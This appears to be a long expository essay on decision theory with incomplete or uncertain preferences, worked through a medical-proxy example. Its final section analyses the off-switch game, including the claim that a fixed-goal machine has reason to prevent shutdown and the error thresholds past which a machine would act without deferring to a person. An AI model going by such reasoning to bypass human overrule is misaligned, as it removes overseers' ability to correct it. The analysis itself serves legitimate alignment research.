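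These comparisons don't require a common scale, because multiplying u2 by ten doesn't change which of two treatments it ranks higher. It also doesn't matter whether the set includes weighted averages of u1 and u2, because if both functions rank one treatment above another, so does every weighted average of them.

### Which options may be chosen?

A partial ranking does not determine which option to choose when none is better than all the others. Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best under at least one function in the set. Aumann suggested permitting any option unless some other single option is better under every function.

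Suppose the set contains every average w·u1 + (1 − w)·u2, where w is a weight from 0 to 1, not a probability. Surgery is best when w is above 1/2, the drug when w is between 1/6 and 1/2, and rest when w is below 1/6, the same thresholds as for the probability of u1. Both rules therefore permit all three. The two rules differ on whether to permit a course of physiotherapy worth 4 under u1 and 2.4 under u2.

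| Option | u1 | u2 | w = 0.05 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | **8** |
| Drug | 8 | 2 | 2.3 | **3.8** | 6.8 |
| Rest | 3 | 3 | **3** | 3 | 3 |
| Physiotherapy | 4 | 2.4 | 2.48 | 2.88 | 3.68 |

Surgery and the drug are worse than physiotherapy under u2, and rest is worse under u1. Aumann's rule therefore permits physiotherapy, since no other treatment is better under both utility functions. Levi's rule forbids it because it isn't best at any weighting of the two. If the proxy can toss a coin between the drug and rest, both rules forbid physiotherapy, because that gamble is worth 5.5 under u1 and 2.5 under u2, which is better than physiotherapy under both.

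Levi's rule is awkward too, because it can permit different options for two sets of utility functions that represent the same preferences. The set containing only u1 and u2 represents the same preferences as the set that also contains their averages. With the smaller set, the proxy may choose surgery or rest but not the drug, which is a compromise between them, because the drug is not best under either u1 or u2. Including the averages seems better for a patient who cares about both a long life and comfort.

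A more permissive rule excludes an option only if its best value is below another option's worst value. This rule would permit the nauseating second drug, whose best value is 7, even though the first drug is better under both functions. Maximin over the set would usually pick a single treatment, but only after the proxy had fixed a common scale.

### Opaque sweetening

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raised a problem about small improvements when the chooser doesn't know which option they improve. Suppose a coin toss has determined which of two sealed envelopes contains a booking for surgery and which contains a place at a rest home. Someone then clips a dollar to the left envelope.

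| Envelope | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Surgery and $1 | Rest and $1 |
| Right | Rest | Surgery |

The contents of each envelope are worth 6.5 on average under u1 and 1.5 under u2, so the dollar makes the left envelope better under both. Levi's rule, which Hare calls prospectism, therefore requires the proxy to take the left envelope. Yet a proxy who could see inside would have no preference, however the coin had landed, because adding a dollar to surgery or rest doesn't make it preferable to the other.

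The rival view is deferentialism. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Limits of Kindness* explains that the view lets people defer to their better-informed selves, so a proxy who knows they would have no preference with full information need not have one now. Formally, deferentialism allows a different utility function for each way the coin might land. If we use u2 for heads and u1 for tails, the right envelope averages 6.5 and the left averages 1.5 plus the dollar, so the proxy may take the right one.

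Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, side with taking the dollar. They defend the principle that people should prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances of outcomes they like better. They also reject the argument from full information. That argument seems weaker than it first appears, because taking the dollar never goes against the informed proxy's preferences, and there is no reason to take the right envelope instead. But *Hard Choices Made Harder* shows that several constraints, each plausible on its own, can't all hold in a decision theory for incomplete preferences, so no theory will satisfy everyone.

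### A better gamble without a better prize

Lederman's own puzzle is harder to dismiss. Mira can play a coin-flip game in which she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles on heads, and gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks on tails. On average she gains one of each. She isn't averse to risk, and a tenth marble is worth as much to her as a fourth, so it seems she should want to play, even though she doesn't prefer either result to what she has now.

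Lederman calls the relevant principle Negative Dominance. It permits a preference for one gamble over another only if some possible prize of the first is preferable to some possible prize of the second. In the patient's case, preferring the drug to a coin toss between surgery and rest violates this principle too. Thesure drug is worth 8 under u1 and 2 under u2, while the toss is worth 6.5 and 1.5, so the drug is better than the toss under both functions. Yet it isn't better than either surgery or rest.

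Rejecting the use of averages for such mixed prizes isn't enough to escape the conflict. Write each prize as a change in matchsticks and then in marbles. Mira is indifferent between her current holdings and a fair coin toss to win or lose four matchsticks, and likewise for marbles. By the independence condition, she should also be indifferent between her holdings and an equal chance of these four prizes:

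(4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4)

Now add four marbles to the second prize and four matchsticks to the fourth. She must prefer the improved lottery:

(4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4)

The first and last prizes both include four matchsticks and differ only in marbles, so an equal chance of them is as good to her as (4, −2). For the same reason, an equal chance of the middle two is as good to her as (−2, 4). The original game's two prizes are (4, −2) and (−2, 4), so she should want to play it after all.

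Anyone who represents preferences by a set of utility functions accepts independence and so must give up Negative Dominance. Lederman keeps Negative Dominance, gives up independence, and shows that the resulting theory is consistent. The envelopes don't force a choice between the two principles, because surgery with a dollar is better than surgery without one. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) uses Negative Dominance to argue against incomparability. It shows that, given incomparability and some background assumptions, Negative Dominance conflicts with the principle that a lottery is better if it clearly improves some people's prospects and leaves everyone else's equally good.

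Negative Dominance looks less attractive when the game is repeated. If Mira had hundreds of marbles and matchsticks and played ten times, she would end up with more of both about two times in three. Negative Dominance would allow her to want to play the whole series but not any single game in it.

### Permissible steps to a worse result

Suppose the patient is booked for surgery with a private room, worth 10.1 under u1 and 0.1 under u2. The proxy swaps this for rest, and later swaps rest for surgery on a shared ward, worth 10 under u1 and 0 under u2. Levi's rule permits each swap when the two options involved are the only ones available, but together the swaps leave the patient worse off under both functions than the original booking would have.

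*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes a repair by Brian Weatherson called Caprice, which requires a single utility function to justify every step. The first swap is justified only if w is at most 0.29, and the second only if w is at least 0.3, so Caprice forbids making both. The drawback is that past choices restrict present ones. A proxy who gave up the private room last week is not allowed to choose surgery now, but a new proxy with the same options is.

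Another repair is to keep the current option unless a new one is better under every function. *Why Not Subagents?* illustrates this with two people who share a pizza and trade it for another only if both prefer the new topping. They can never end up with a pizza both like less than the one they started with, but they can miss gains. Suppose the patient's current treatment is worth 5 under u1 and 1.4 under u2, and the hospital is equally likely to offer surgery or rest. A proxy following this rule would refuse surgery because it is no better under u2, and rest because it is no better under u1. Accepting whichever was offered would be worth 6.5 under u1 and 1.5 under u2 on average, which is better under both.

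### Moral theories with imprecise values

Some moral theories also leave comparisons open, which is a problem for anyone who wants to average over them. Jennifer Carr argues in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* that credible theories rarely just rank options. It would be absurd for a theory to say that giving $5,000 to a malaria charity is better than giving $4,999, and that both are better than bombing a school, but leave open whether the bombing is much worse than either gift. When a theory does leave comparisons open, Carr proposes giving each option a range of values. The range doesn't express doubt about some precise value, just as saying that Chile's latitude ranges from 17 to 56 degrees south doesn't express doubt about where Chile is.

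Someone torn between two such theories has to combine their utility functions. In Carr's example, the theories are equally probable and each has two functions, x and y. These are the averages for options A and B:

| Function from each theory | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| x and x | 4.5 | 1 |
| y and y | 0 | 2 |
| x and y | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| y and x | 2 | 1.5 |

Levi's rule permits both options if only the first two combinations count, and A alone if only the last two count. Nothing obvious makes either choice of combinations correct, since the theories are rivals and making one more precise usually has no bearing on the other.

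One response is to compare options only by their highest and lowest values across the utility functions, but this lets a small improvement settle a choice between incomparable options, which it shouldn't. Suppose a Taiwanese restaurant is worth 3 under one function and 1 under another, while an Indian restaurant is worth 1 under the first and 3 under the second. Both have a highest value of 3 and a lowest value of 1, so a dollar off at the Taiwanese restaurant would settle the choice.

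Another option is to include every combination of ways to make the theories' values precise, but this ignores real connections between theories. Two theories might agree completely about the imprecise value of self-realisation, while only one of them also values happiness. An outcome with both self-realisation and happiness must then be worth more on the theory that values happiness, however we make the value of self-realisation precise. Some combinations would reverse this by giving self-realisation a higher value on the other theory.

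Carr prefers to leave theories out and state hypotheses about the options themselves, for example that one act has an imprecise value but is definitely worse than another. These hypotheses already include the connections, though people still have to decide which hypotheses to take seriously.

Carr's approach also covers precise theories that are only roughly comparable. Suppose a unit of u2 is worth somewhere between 1 and 5 units of u1, and there is no more precise fact about its worth. The proxy can then treat every multiplier in that range as admissible. Levi's rule permits surgery, which has the highest average at the lower end of the range, and the drug, which has the highest average at the upper end. It does not permit rest.

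### Leaving a machine's objective incomplete

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that machines that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not rank every pair of outcomes. The argument rests on theorems about comparing populations of different sizes. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking can meet these four conditions, illustrated here with a welfare level of 100 as very high and 3 as very low:

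| Condition | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Quality | Some population at 100 is at least as good as any population at 3 |
| Dominance addition | Raising that population to 101 and adding people at 1 doesn't make things worse |
| Inequality aversion | If enough people are added, having everyone at 2 would be at least as good |
| Egalitarian dominance | Having the same number of people at 3 would be better still |

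The last three conditions together imply that the huge population at 3 is better than the original one at 100, which contradicts the first.

Eckersley would leave some of these comparisons open instead of rejecting a condition. At least two must be open, because if only one were, the other three would settle it by transitivity. A machine could instead assign probabilities to complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and some condition has at least a 25% chance of being violated. For a cycle of n conditions, that minimum is 1/n.

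No one has to accept incompleteness because of the theorems, since one could give up one of their conditions instead. Some philosophers do this by accepting that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree about it, which is a political argument as much as a mathematical one.

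Probabilities alone don't avoid the problem either. If each ranking has a utility function, averaging those functions produces a single complete ranking, and the theorem applies to it. Eckersley suggests acting only when one option is more likely than any other, by some margin, to be the best, and otherwise asking for supervision. Other possibilities are doing nothing, choosing at random or searching for a clearly better option. Eckersley concedes that none of these is ideal. In an emergency, doing nothing may be the worst option under every ranking.

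### Learning from people who may decline to choose

A machine can learn incomplete preferences only from people who are able to express them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, let a person select several options from a list. In their example, a simulated person has two hidden utility functions and the options are points on a line:

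| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 7.25 | 1.79 |
| 5.2 | 9.10 | 8.88 |
| 6.8 | 9.47 | 3.05 |

A person offered options 2.8 and 6.8 selects only 6.8, which is better on both utility functions. When offered 5.2 and 6.8, the person selects both, because each is better on one function. The learning algorithm starts with a probability distribution over pairs of smooth functions. It then rules out any pair under which one selected option beats another on both functions, or a rejected option beats all the selected ones on either function. After 100 choices among 60 options, its estimates closely matched the hidden functions.

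This recovers only how each function ranks the options, so the result can't be used to average the functions or compare gambles. The learner also has to know what rule the person uses to select options. If offered all three treatments, a patient who selects whatever is best under u1 or u2 would name surgery and rest, while a patient who selects every unbeaten option would also name the drug.

Most surveys used to train chatbots don't allow such answers. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person whom a survey forces to choose between incomparable options can look like someone who makes random mistakes. They assume that the person settles each conflict by weighting the two functions, with a weight on u1 that varies slightly from one occasion to the next. If the weight has mean t and a small standard deviation τ, then

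P(x over y) ≈ Φ([t·Δ1 + (1 − t)·Δ2] / (τ·|Δ1 − Δ2|))

Here Δ1 and Δ2 are the advantages of x over y under u1 and u2, and Φ gives the probability that a standard bell curve falls below a value. For a patient with a mean weight of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the results are:

| Forced choice | Weight on u1 needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery over drug | above 1/2 | 16% |
| Surgery over rest | above 3/10 | 84% |
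| Drug over rest | above 1/6 | 99% |
| Drug over nauseating drug | any | 100% |

The two drugs differ by 1 unit of utility under each function, while surgery and rest differ by 7 units under u1 and 3 under u2. The patient never chooses the nauseating drug over the other one but sometimes reverses a choice between surgery and rest. From these choices, a learner that assumes one utility function and equal noise for every pair would wrongly infer that the two drugs differ enormously in utility.

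Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual way of collecting preferences for AI alignment is fundamentally flawed. They also show that letting people say two options are incomparable restores some of their results about the off-switch game, a model of when a machine should let a person overrule it. They prove that forced choices can mislead a learner, but they don't show how often real annotators face incomparable options.

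An option to abstain would not fully solve the problem, because people also abstain when two options are too close to tell apart. Benavoli and colleagues model this with a single utility function and a threshold σ, below which the person notices no difference. As with options that can't be ranked, a small improvement to one option may not make such a person prefer it. Suppose σ is 1, rest is worth 0.6, and better nursing raises the value of surgery from 0 to 1.2. The person notices the better nursing but can't tell whether either version of surgery is better or worse than rest.

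Two such improvements in a row would distinguish the cases. If the patient notices each one, the best version of surgery is more than 2σ above the original, so the two versions can't both be within σ of rest. A patient who still has no preference between rest and any version of surgery must have another reason for abstaining. Perhaps no ranking exists, or the patient hasn't yet had time to work one out.

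## When is it worth learning more before choosing?

If the proxy has to decide today, averaging over u1 and u2 favours surgery, with a value of 6. But suppose the patient's oldest friend could say for certain which function is correct. The proxy would then choose surgery under u1 and rest under u2, so the expected value of asking the friend first is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2

The gain of 1.2 is the value of the information, so the proxy should give up at most 1.2 units of the patient's utility to hear the answer before choosing.

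The spread of the posterior makes no difference to someone who averages and must choose now, but it matters a great deal once learning is possible. One proxy in the earlier example was evenly split between two possible patients. The first valued surgery at 16, the drug at 5.6 and rest at −7, and the second valued them at −4, 5.6 and 13. The averages are the same as before, but this proxy would expect 14.5 after learning which patient it was, a gain of 8.5. Both proxies should choose surgery if they must choose today, but the evenly split one should accept a much longer delay to find out more.

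These gains depend on the common scale and the decision rule. If we multiply u2 by five, the drug becomes the best choice today, at 8.8, and the friend's answer is worth 3.2. Under maximin, rest guarantees 3 today, and the worst result after a certain answer is still 3, so the proxy would refuse to wait if waiting caused any loss. Under minimax regret, the drug's largest regret is 2 and a certain answer would reduce it to 0, so the proxy would accept a loss of up to 2 from waiting.

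### Answers that would change the choice

Suppose instead that the friend is right 80% of the time, whichever function is correct. The proxy then has these averages to choose from:

| Friend's answer | Probability | P(u1) afterwards | Surgery | Drug | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.56 | 0.86 | **8.57** | 7.14 | 3 |
| u2 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 2.73 | **3.64** | 3 |

The expected value of asking is 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 3.64 = 6.4. You would still choose surgery if the answer were "u1", so the whole gain of 0.4 comes from the answer "u2", after which you would choose the drug. You wouldn't choose rest, because the friend could be wrong.

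A friend who was right only 60% of the time would be no help, because the answer "u2" would lower the probability of u1 only to 0.5, where surgery and the drug tie. At 68%, the accuracy that Shalowitz and colleagues found for surrogates, asking is worth 6.16. Only a friend who was right more than 88% of the time could persuade the proxy to choose rest.

A question can remove a lot of uncertainty and still be useless for choosing a treatment. Suppose a patient with u1 might want the extra years for any of four equally likely purposes, none of which affects the value of the treatments. Asking about the purpose would provide 1.2 bits of information on average, compared with 0.97 for asking whether u1 or u2 is correct, but no answer about the purpose would change which treatment is best.

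Sometimes two pieces of information are useful only together. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) gives an example, adapted here to Jill, the doctor choosing between a drug that causes drowsiness and one that leaves a rash. Suppose the bottles have lost their labels and she has no idea which result her patient would prefer. The preferred result is worth 1 and the other 0, so either bottle is worth 0.5 on average. Identifying the drugs wouldn't help if she didn't know which one he wanted, and asking him wouldn't help if she couldn't tell the bottles apart. Doing both would guarantee a result worth 1.

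If Jill already knew her patient's preference, identifying the drugs would be worth 0.5 by itself. Her uncertainty about his preference makes that information less useful here, but Houlding shows that uncertainty about values can also make facts more useful. If Jill were certain that her patient didn't care which result he got, she would have no reason to identify the drugs, but she would have one if she began to suspect that he cared a great deal.

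### Learning by experience

Cyert and DeGroot's adaptive utility applies this reasoning to people who learn what they like by trying things. Houlding illustrates it with a woman who has often eaten apples but never a banana. An apple is worth 1 to her. A banana is worth 0 with probability p and 2 otherwise, and she will learn which after one taste.

If she is choosing a single meal, she should take the banana only if p is below 0.5. If she is choosing two, the first can inform the second. Two apples are worth 2. Starting with the banana gives her 0 and then an apple if she dislikes it, or two bananas worth 2 each if she likes it:

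p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p

This is more than 2 whenever p is below 2/3. At p = 0.6, a banana is worth only 0.8 on average, less than an apple, but she should still try it. With n meals the threshold rises to n/(n + 1), so someone planning nine meals should try the banana even if she is 89% sure that she will dislike it. She should try it at the first meal. Houlding shows that delaying information never makes it more valuable, because it can then guide fewer decisions.

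Experience is less useful when it is unreliable. In a three-meal version, a banana has a 40% chance of being worth 1.5 and a 60% chance of being worth 0.5, and a taste gives the right impression only 70% of the time. Starting with the banana is then worth about 3.02, barely above the 3 she would get from eating only apples. If one taste were conclusive, starting with the banana would be worth 3.3.

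People can also learn without knowing exactly how much they enjoyed something. In another of Houlding's examples, the owner of an unreliable machine doesn't know how much its faults will matter to them. The best plan over three periods is to keep the machine for one period and then replace it only if the experience was worse than expected.

Some evidence suggests that people experiment in this way. Houlding describes a study by Erdem and Keane of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers tried brands partly to learn about them fitted slightly better than one in which they bought whatever seemed best at the time. But Houlding notes that those shoppers were unsure about the detergents' qualities, which is different from being unsure how much they valued those qualities.

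Cyert and DeGroot also claimed that the prospect of learning should affect someone's first choice even if that choice has no influence on what they will learn. Houlding considers this a mistake and thinks that such a person should choose as if no information were coming. Houlding is right about fruit, because eating an apple today leaves tomorrow's options open. But if the friend will visit tomorrow whatever the proxy does, the prospect of that visit should affect the proxy's choice today. Surgery is irreversible, so the friend's answer can only be useful if the proxy chooses a day of rest first.

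### Choosing the next question

Trying things out is often slow or dangerous, so researchers have developed ways to choose informative questions instead. Houlding describes how Chajewska, Koller and Parr did this for women deciding whether to have prenatal tests. The possible questions were whether the woman would accept particular gambles. Their method is to ask the question with the highest expected value of information, update the probabilities, and repeat until no question is worth more than a fixed threshold.

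Looking only one question ahead can end an interview too soon. Another memory like the proxy's first, with likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4, would be worth nothing alone, since it could lower the probability of u1 only to 0.5, where the drug is still no better than surgery. But two new memories that both pointed to u2 would lower it to 0.4, where the drug is better by 0.4. This has a probability of 0.24, so the two memories together are worth 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096.

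Boutilier's 2002 paper avoids this problem by planning the software's whole interview with the user. It treats the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the user's utility function, and the posterior represents what the software has learned about it so far. At each step the software either asks another question, which carries a penalty, or makes the decision.

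A proxy who planned this way would look for a second memory only if the first pointed to u2, which has a probability of 0.48. The expected number of searches is therefore 1.48, and the plan is worthwhile if each search lowers utility by less than 0.096/1.48, or about 0.065. Planning further ahead quickly becomes difficult because the number of possible histories multiplies with every step. Houlding kept the machine example to three decisions for this reason.

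Without a posterior, one can choose the question that minimizes the largest regret possible after the answer. If the $30 lamp is worth between $20 and $50, buying it without asking anything risks up to $10 of regret. Asking whether it is worth more than $35 would halve the range of possible values but could still leave $5 of regret. Asking whether it is worth more than $30 would leave none, because either answer would settle whether to buy it.

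It is worth learning the whole utility function when the same answers will guide many decisions. Chen and colleagues ask about the amount of money whose utility is most uncertain. Suppose a client's possible gains run from $0 to $100,000, with utilities of 0 and 1 at the ends. The client is risk-averse or risk-neutral, and an extra dollar is never worth more than ten times the average dollar. The utility of $10,000 could then be anything from 0.1 to 1, a wider range than for any other amount. Their method therefore offers a choice between a sure $10,000 and a 55% chance of $100,000, and either answer halves the range. An older method picks the sure amount at random. If it picked $70,000, the client's answer would be less informative, because that utility is already known to lie between 0.7 and 1.

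Chen and colleagues tested these methods on a simulated client with money in five funds and cash. They also included a polyhedral method, which represents each candidate as a point in space and tries to cut the region of remaining candidates through its centre. For each method, they compared the client's weekly returns with those of a portfolio based on the true utility function. Converted to percentage points, the typical (root-mean-square) differences were:

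| Questions answered | Most uncertain amount | Random amount | Better polyhedral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.42 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| 11 | **0.95** | 1.88 | 1.56 |
| 22 | **0.68** | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| 44 | **0.59** | 1.24 | 1.05 |

With Chen and colleagues' method, the first 11 answers reduced the difference by 1.47 points and the next 33 by only 0.36. These figures don't measure how much better off the client was, since two portfolios can have different returns and be almost equally good for the client. The simulated client also never made a mistake, though a real client might. Chen and colleagues prove that their method eventually finds the true function if every answer is correct. But for this client, their upper bound on the error in utility after m questions is 400·log₂(m)/m. This stays above 1, the largest possible error, until m reaches about 4,900, so the bound guarantees nothing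 for an interview of realistic length.

Questions about lotteries can also mislead because people don't always take probabilities at face value. Suppose a client gives $10,000 a utility of 0.5 but treats a 55% chance as if it were 45%. The client would take the sure $10,000 over the lottery, and software that ignored the distortion would put the utility of $10,000 at 0.55 or more. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, adapt the polyhedral method to learn the utilities and the distortion together. They keep a set of possible pairs, each containing a utility function and a function that distorts probabilities. The software finds the centre of this set and its longest direction, and uses them to design a question that divides the set through its centre. Some questions cover gains, others cover losses, and a third type compares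 the value of the largest gain with that of the largest loss.

### Refining the options

These methods take the options as given, but thinking about an option can reveal that it contains several more specific ones. London and Mohseni call this value refinement and prove that it has positive expected utility under certain conditions. They model it by splitting an option A into two versions. Let q be the probability that choosing A without further thought would lead to the first version, and let x and y be the values the person will assign to the two versions after thinking about them.

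The theorem assumes that q is strictly between 0 and 1 and that x and y have some chance of being different. It also assumes a reflection principle:

U(A) = E[q·x + (1 − q)·y]

This requires A's present value to equal the value the person expects it to have after reflection. Someone who expects reflection to make surgery look worse on the whole should already value it less.

The proof compares the better version with the average. The larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and it is strictly larger if they differ. Someone who refines the best available option can then choose its better version, so

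E[max(x, y)] > E[q·x + (1 − q)·y] = U(A)

Suppose the patient could have surgery at a local hospital or a distant one, and would be equally likely to go to either if the proxy gave it no further thought. The proxy expects surgery to be worth 7 at one hospital and 5 at the other, but doesn't yet know which is which. Without further thought, surgery is worth 6 on average. A proxy who thinks about the hospitals first will choose the one where it is worth 7.

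The gain depends on being able to choose between the versions. If the proxy instead divided surgery into operations with and without complications, the distinction would not help, because the proxy can't choose to avoid complications. When the choice is available, refinement comes with a stronger guarantee than ordinary evidence does. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under standard conditions, free evidence can't lower expected utility, but it may not raise it either. For example, advice from a friend who is right only 60% of the time may be too unreliable to change the decision.

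Refinement may also help a proxy who can't weigh a long life against comfort. Suppose surgery with ordinary aftercare is worth 9.5 under u1 and −4 under u2, while surgery with specialist pain control is worth 10.5 and 4. If the two versions are equally likely, their values average 10 and 0, the original values of surgery. Surgery with pain control is better than the drug, rest and surgery with ordinary aftercare under both functions, so the proxy can choose it without a common scale or a posterior. Even someone who thinks it wrong to trade one of these values against the other could accept it.

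London and Mohseni's general result about such dilemmas is weaker than this example. They prove that refinement has some chance, possibly tiny, of revealing an option that is best on every value. But they assume that the person already considers a range of such results possible, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The dilemma remains if refinement doesn't reveal such an option.

London and Mohseni also apply refinement to conflicts between people, where ordinary information can do harm because others may react to it. When two people bargain over something that turns out to have two parts, both can expect to gain if they may value the parts differently. The arborist takes all the seeds and the baker takes all the rind, so each gets twice the payoff of half an orange. London and Mohseni prove a similar result for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The proof assumes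 that the changes refinement reveals don't tend to help one player at the other's expense, which may be too optimistic about determined rivals.

### The cost of waiting

London and Mohseni's main theorem leaves out any burden of refinement. A further result subtracts a fixed amount for each refinement and assumes that the expected gains shrink towards zero. A person should then continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the amount subtracted. If the expected gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 and the amount subtracted each time is 0.2, the person should stop after three refinements, with an expected net gain of 1.15.

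However, the gains from learning don't always shrink. One new memory was worth nothing to the proxy, but two together were worth 0.096. A proxy who stopped as soon as the next step didn't look worth taking would never discover that the patient's other choices favoured the drug.

Delay may also reduce the value of one option more than the others. Suppose that while the proxy waits for the friend who is right 80% of the time, the illness progresses and reduces the value of surgery under u1 from 10 to 9. The expected value of waiting would fall from 6.4 to 5.92, so the proxy should choose surgery today. A friend who knew the answer for certain would still be worth waiting for, because the expected value would be 6.6.

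### Discovering values or changing them

The case for reflection assumes that a person's later judgement is better than their present one. London and Mohseni say they are modelling a clearer understanding of someone's existing commitments, not a transformation of their preferences. But their formal assumptions don't guarantee this. Suppose the two hospitals are equally good, but the proxy's mood will make one seem worth 7 and the other 5. The average is still 6, so the reflection principle holds, and the theorem implies a gain of 1 from reflection. But the patient gains nothing, because the proxy has only chosen the overrated hospital. To rule this out, the value the proxy assigns to each hospital after reflection would also have to be correct on average.

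If reflection really changes someone's values, it can even do harm by their present standards. Consider a conscious patient who certainly has u1 now and would choose surgery, worth 10. Joining a support group would leave u1 unchanged with probability 0.6 and replace it with u2 with probability 0.4, after which the patient would choose rest. By the patient's present values, joining is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2

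This is the same sum as for the friend who knows the correct function, and it leads to the same treatments with the same probabilities. Yet asking the friend is a gain of 1.2 and joining the group is a loss of 2.8, because the friend reveals which function was correct all along, whereas the group may give the patient a new one. A patient who had come to accept u2 would disagree that joining was a loss, because under u2 rest is worth 3 and surgery is worth 0.

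It can be hard to tell whether people have learned more about their tastes or their tastes have changed. Cyert and DeGroot explained fads by saying that people revise their beliefs about what they like, but Houlding thinks it more likely that their tastes change. Purchases alone may not show which explanation is right, since people would stop buying the product in either case.

Houlding also describes Witsenhausen's proposal that people whose preferences may change should choose as if their present preferences will last, and re-evaluate those preferences before each new decision. They don't have to predict how their preferences will change, but they can end up making early commitments that are hard to reverse. For example, a patient who chooses surgery can't undo it if they later come to care more about comfort, whereas they could stop taking the drug.

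## Does uncertainty about preferences give a machine reason to defer to people?

People who build AI systems often want a machine to let a person overrule it or switch it off. This is stronger than asking for advice, since a proxy who consults the patient's friend is free to ignore the answer. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that the machine's reasons change if its goal is to satisfy a person's preferences and it is uncertain what those are.

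### The off-switch game

In their game, the machine can carry out an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to allow it. Let U be how much better the action is for the person than switching off. Acting is then worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. A rational person allows the action only if U is not negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This can't be less than the value of acting or of switching off, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0.

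Suppose a machine now manages the patient's care, and the patient has recovered enough to answer yes or no. The machine is considering a further operation, which is worth 4 if u1 is correct and −5 if u2 is correct. With the posterior of 0.6 for u1, its options have these values:

- Acting: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−5) = 0.4
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4

Deferring is 2 units better than acting because the patient would refuse the operation if u2 were correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information can't lower expected utility.

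The argument works only if the patient's answer depends on U. If lightning switched the machine off half the time, whatever the operation was worth, leaving the switch exposed would be worth 0.2 and acting would still be worth 0.4. The machine must also be uncertain about U. If it were sure the operation was worth 4, it would expect a rational patient to agree, so asking would gain nothing, and any chance of a mistaken refusal would make acting better than asking.

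### People who make mistakes

Suppose the patient gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever candidate is correct. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−5) × e = 2.4 − 4.4e

This falls below 0.4, the value of acting, when e is above 5/11, or about 45%. A patient who errs that often is little better than a coin. But the machine tolerates far fewer mistakes when it is more confident:

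| Probability that the operation is worth 4 | Acting | Deferring, if the patient never errs | Error rate above which the machine acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |

Sometimes we would not want a machine to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

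*The Off-Switch Game* analyzes human error by assuming that the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops both assumptions. It represents a person who errs as a rational player whose utility function has some probability of being reversed, which allows standard game theory to be applied. The machine's best choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and how often the person decides correctly in each case.

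Separating the two kinds of mistake is useful because they affect the machine differently. If the patient refuses a good operation with probability f and accepts a bad one with probability b, deferring is better than acting by

2(1 − b) − 2.4f

If a patient accepted every operation, b would be 1 and f would be 0, and deferring would be worth exactly as much as acting. Too much trust therefore never gives the machine a reason to bypass the patient, but mistaken refusals can. The machine would stop deferring to a patient who refused more than five sixths of the good operations, even if the patient also refused every bad one.

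Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that real people don't try to minimise their own utility. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with only two options, someone who makes a mistake picks the same option as someone trying to minimise utility. Their more serious objection is that Wängberg and colleagues' machine starts with beliefs about U and never learns anything about the person's preferences.

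In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the person first sends the machine a set of choices between pairs of options. The machine uses them to compute a posterior over the person's utility function, and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. Suppose that, according to the posterior, a new option is better than the status quo by m on average, with a standard deviation of s, and that the random error in the person's comparison has a standard deviation of n. Deferring is then worth

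m·Φ(m/S) + (s²/S)·φ(m/S), where S = √(s² + n²)

Φ is again the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value, and φ is the height of the curve at that value. If m and n are both 1, acting is worth 1, while deferring is worth 1.32 when s is 2 and 0.87 when s is 0.5. When s is 0, the second term vanishes and deferring is always worse than acting. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that if people make mistakes, a machine will defer only if it is uncertain about their utility function.

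They also simulated 1,000 utility functions and gave the machine 30 noisy choices based on each. A machine that kept only its best estimate never deferred, as the theorem implies. Machines that used any of three approximations to the full posterior sometimes deferred, and the choice of approximation made little difference. If asking reduces utility at all, a machine without uncertainty won't defer even to someone who never makes mistakes.

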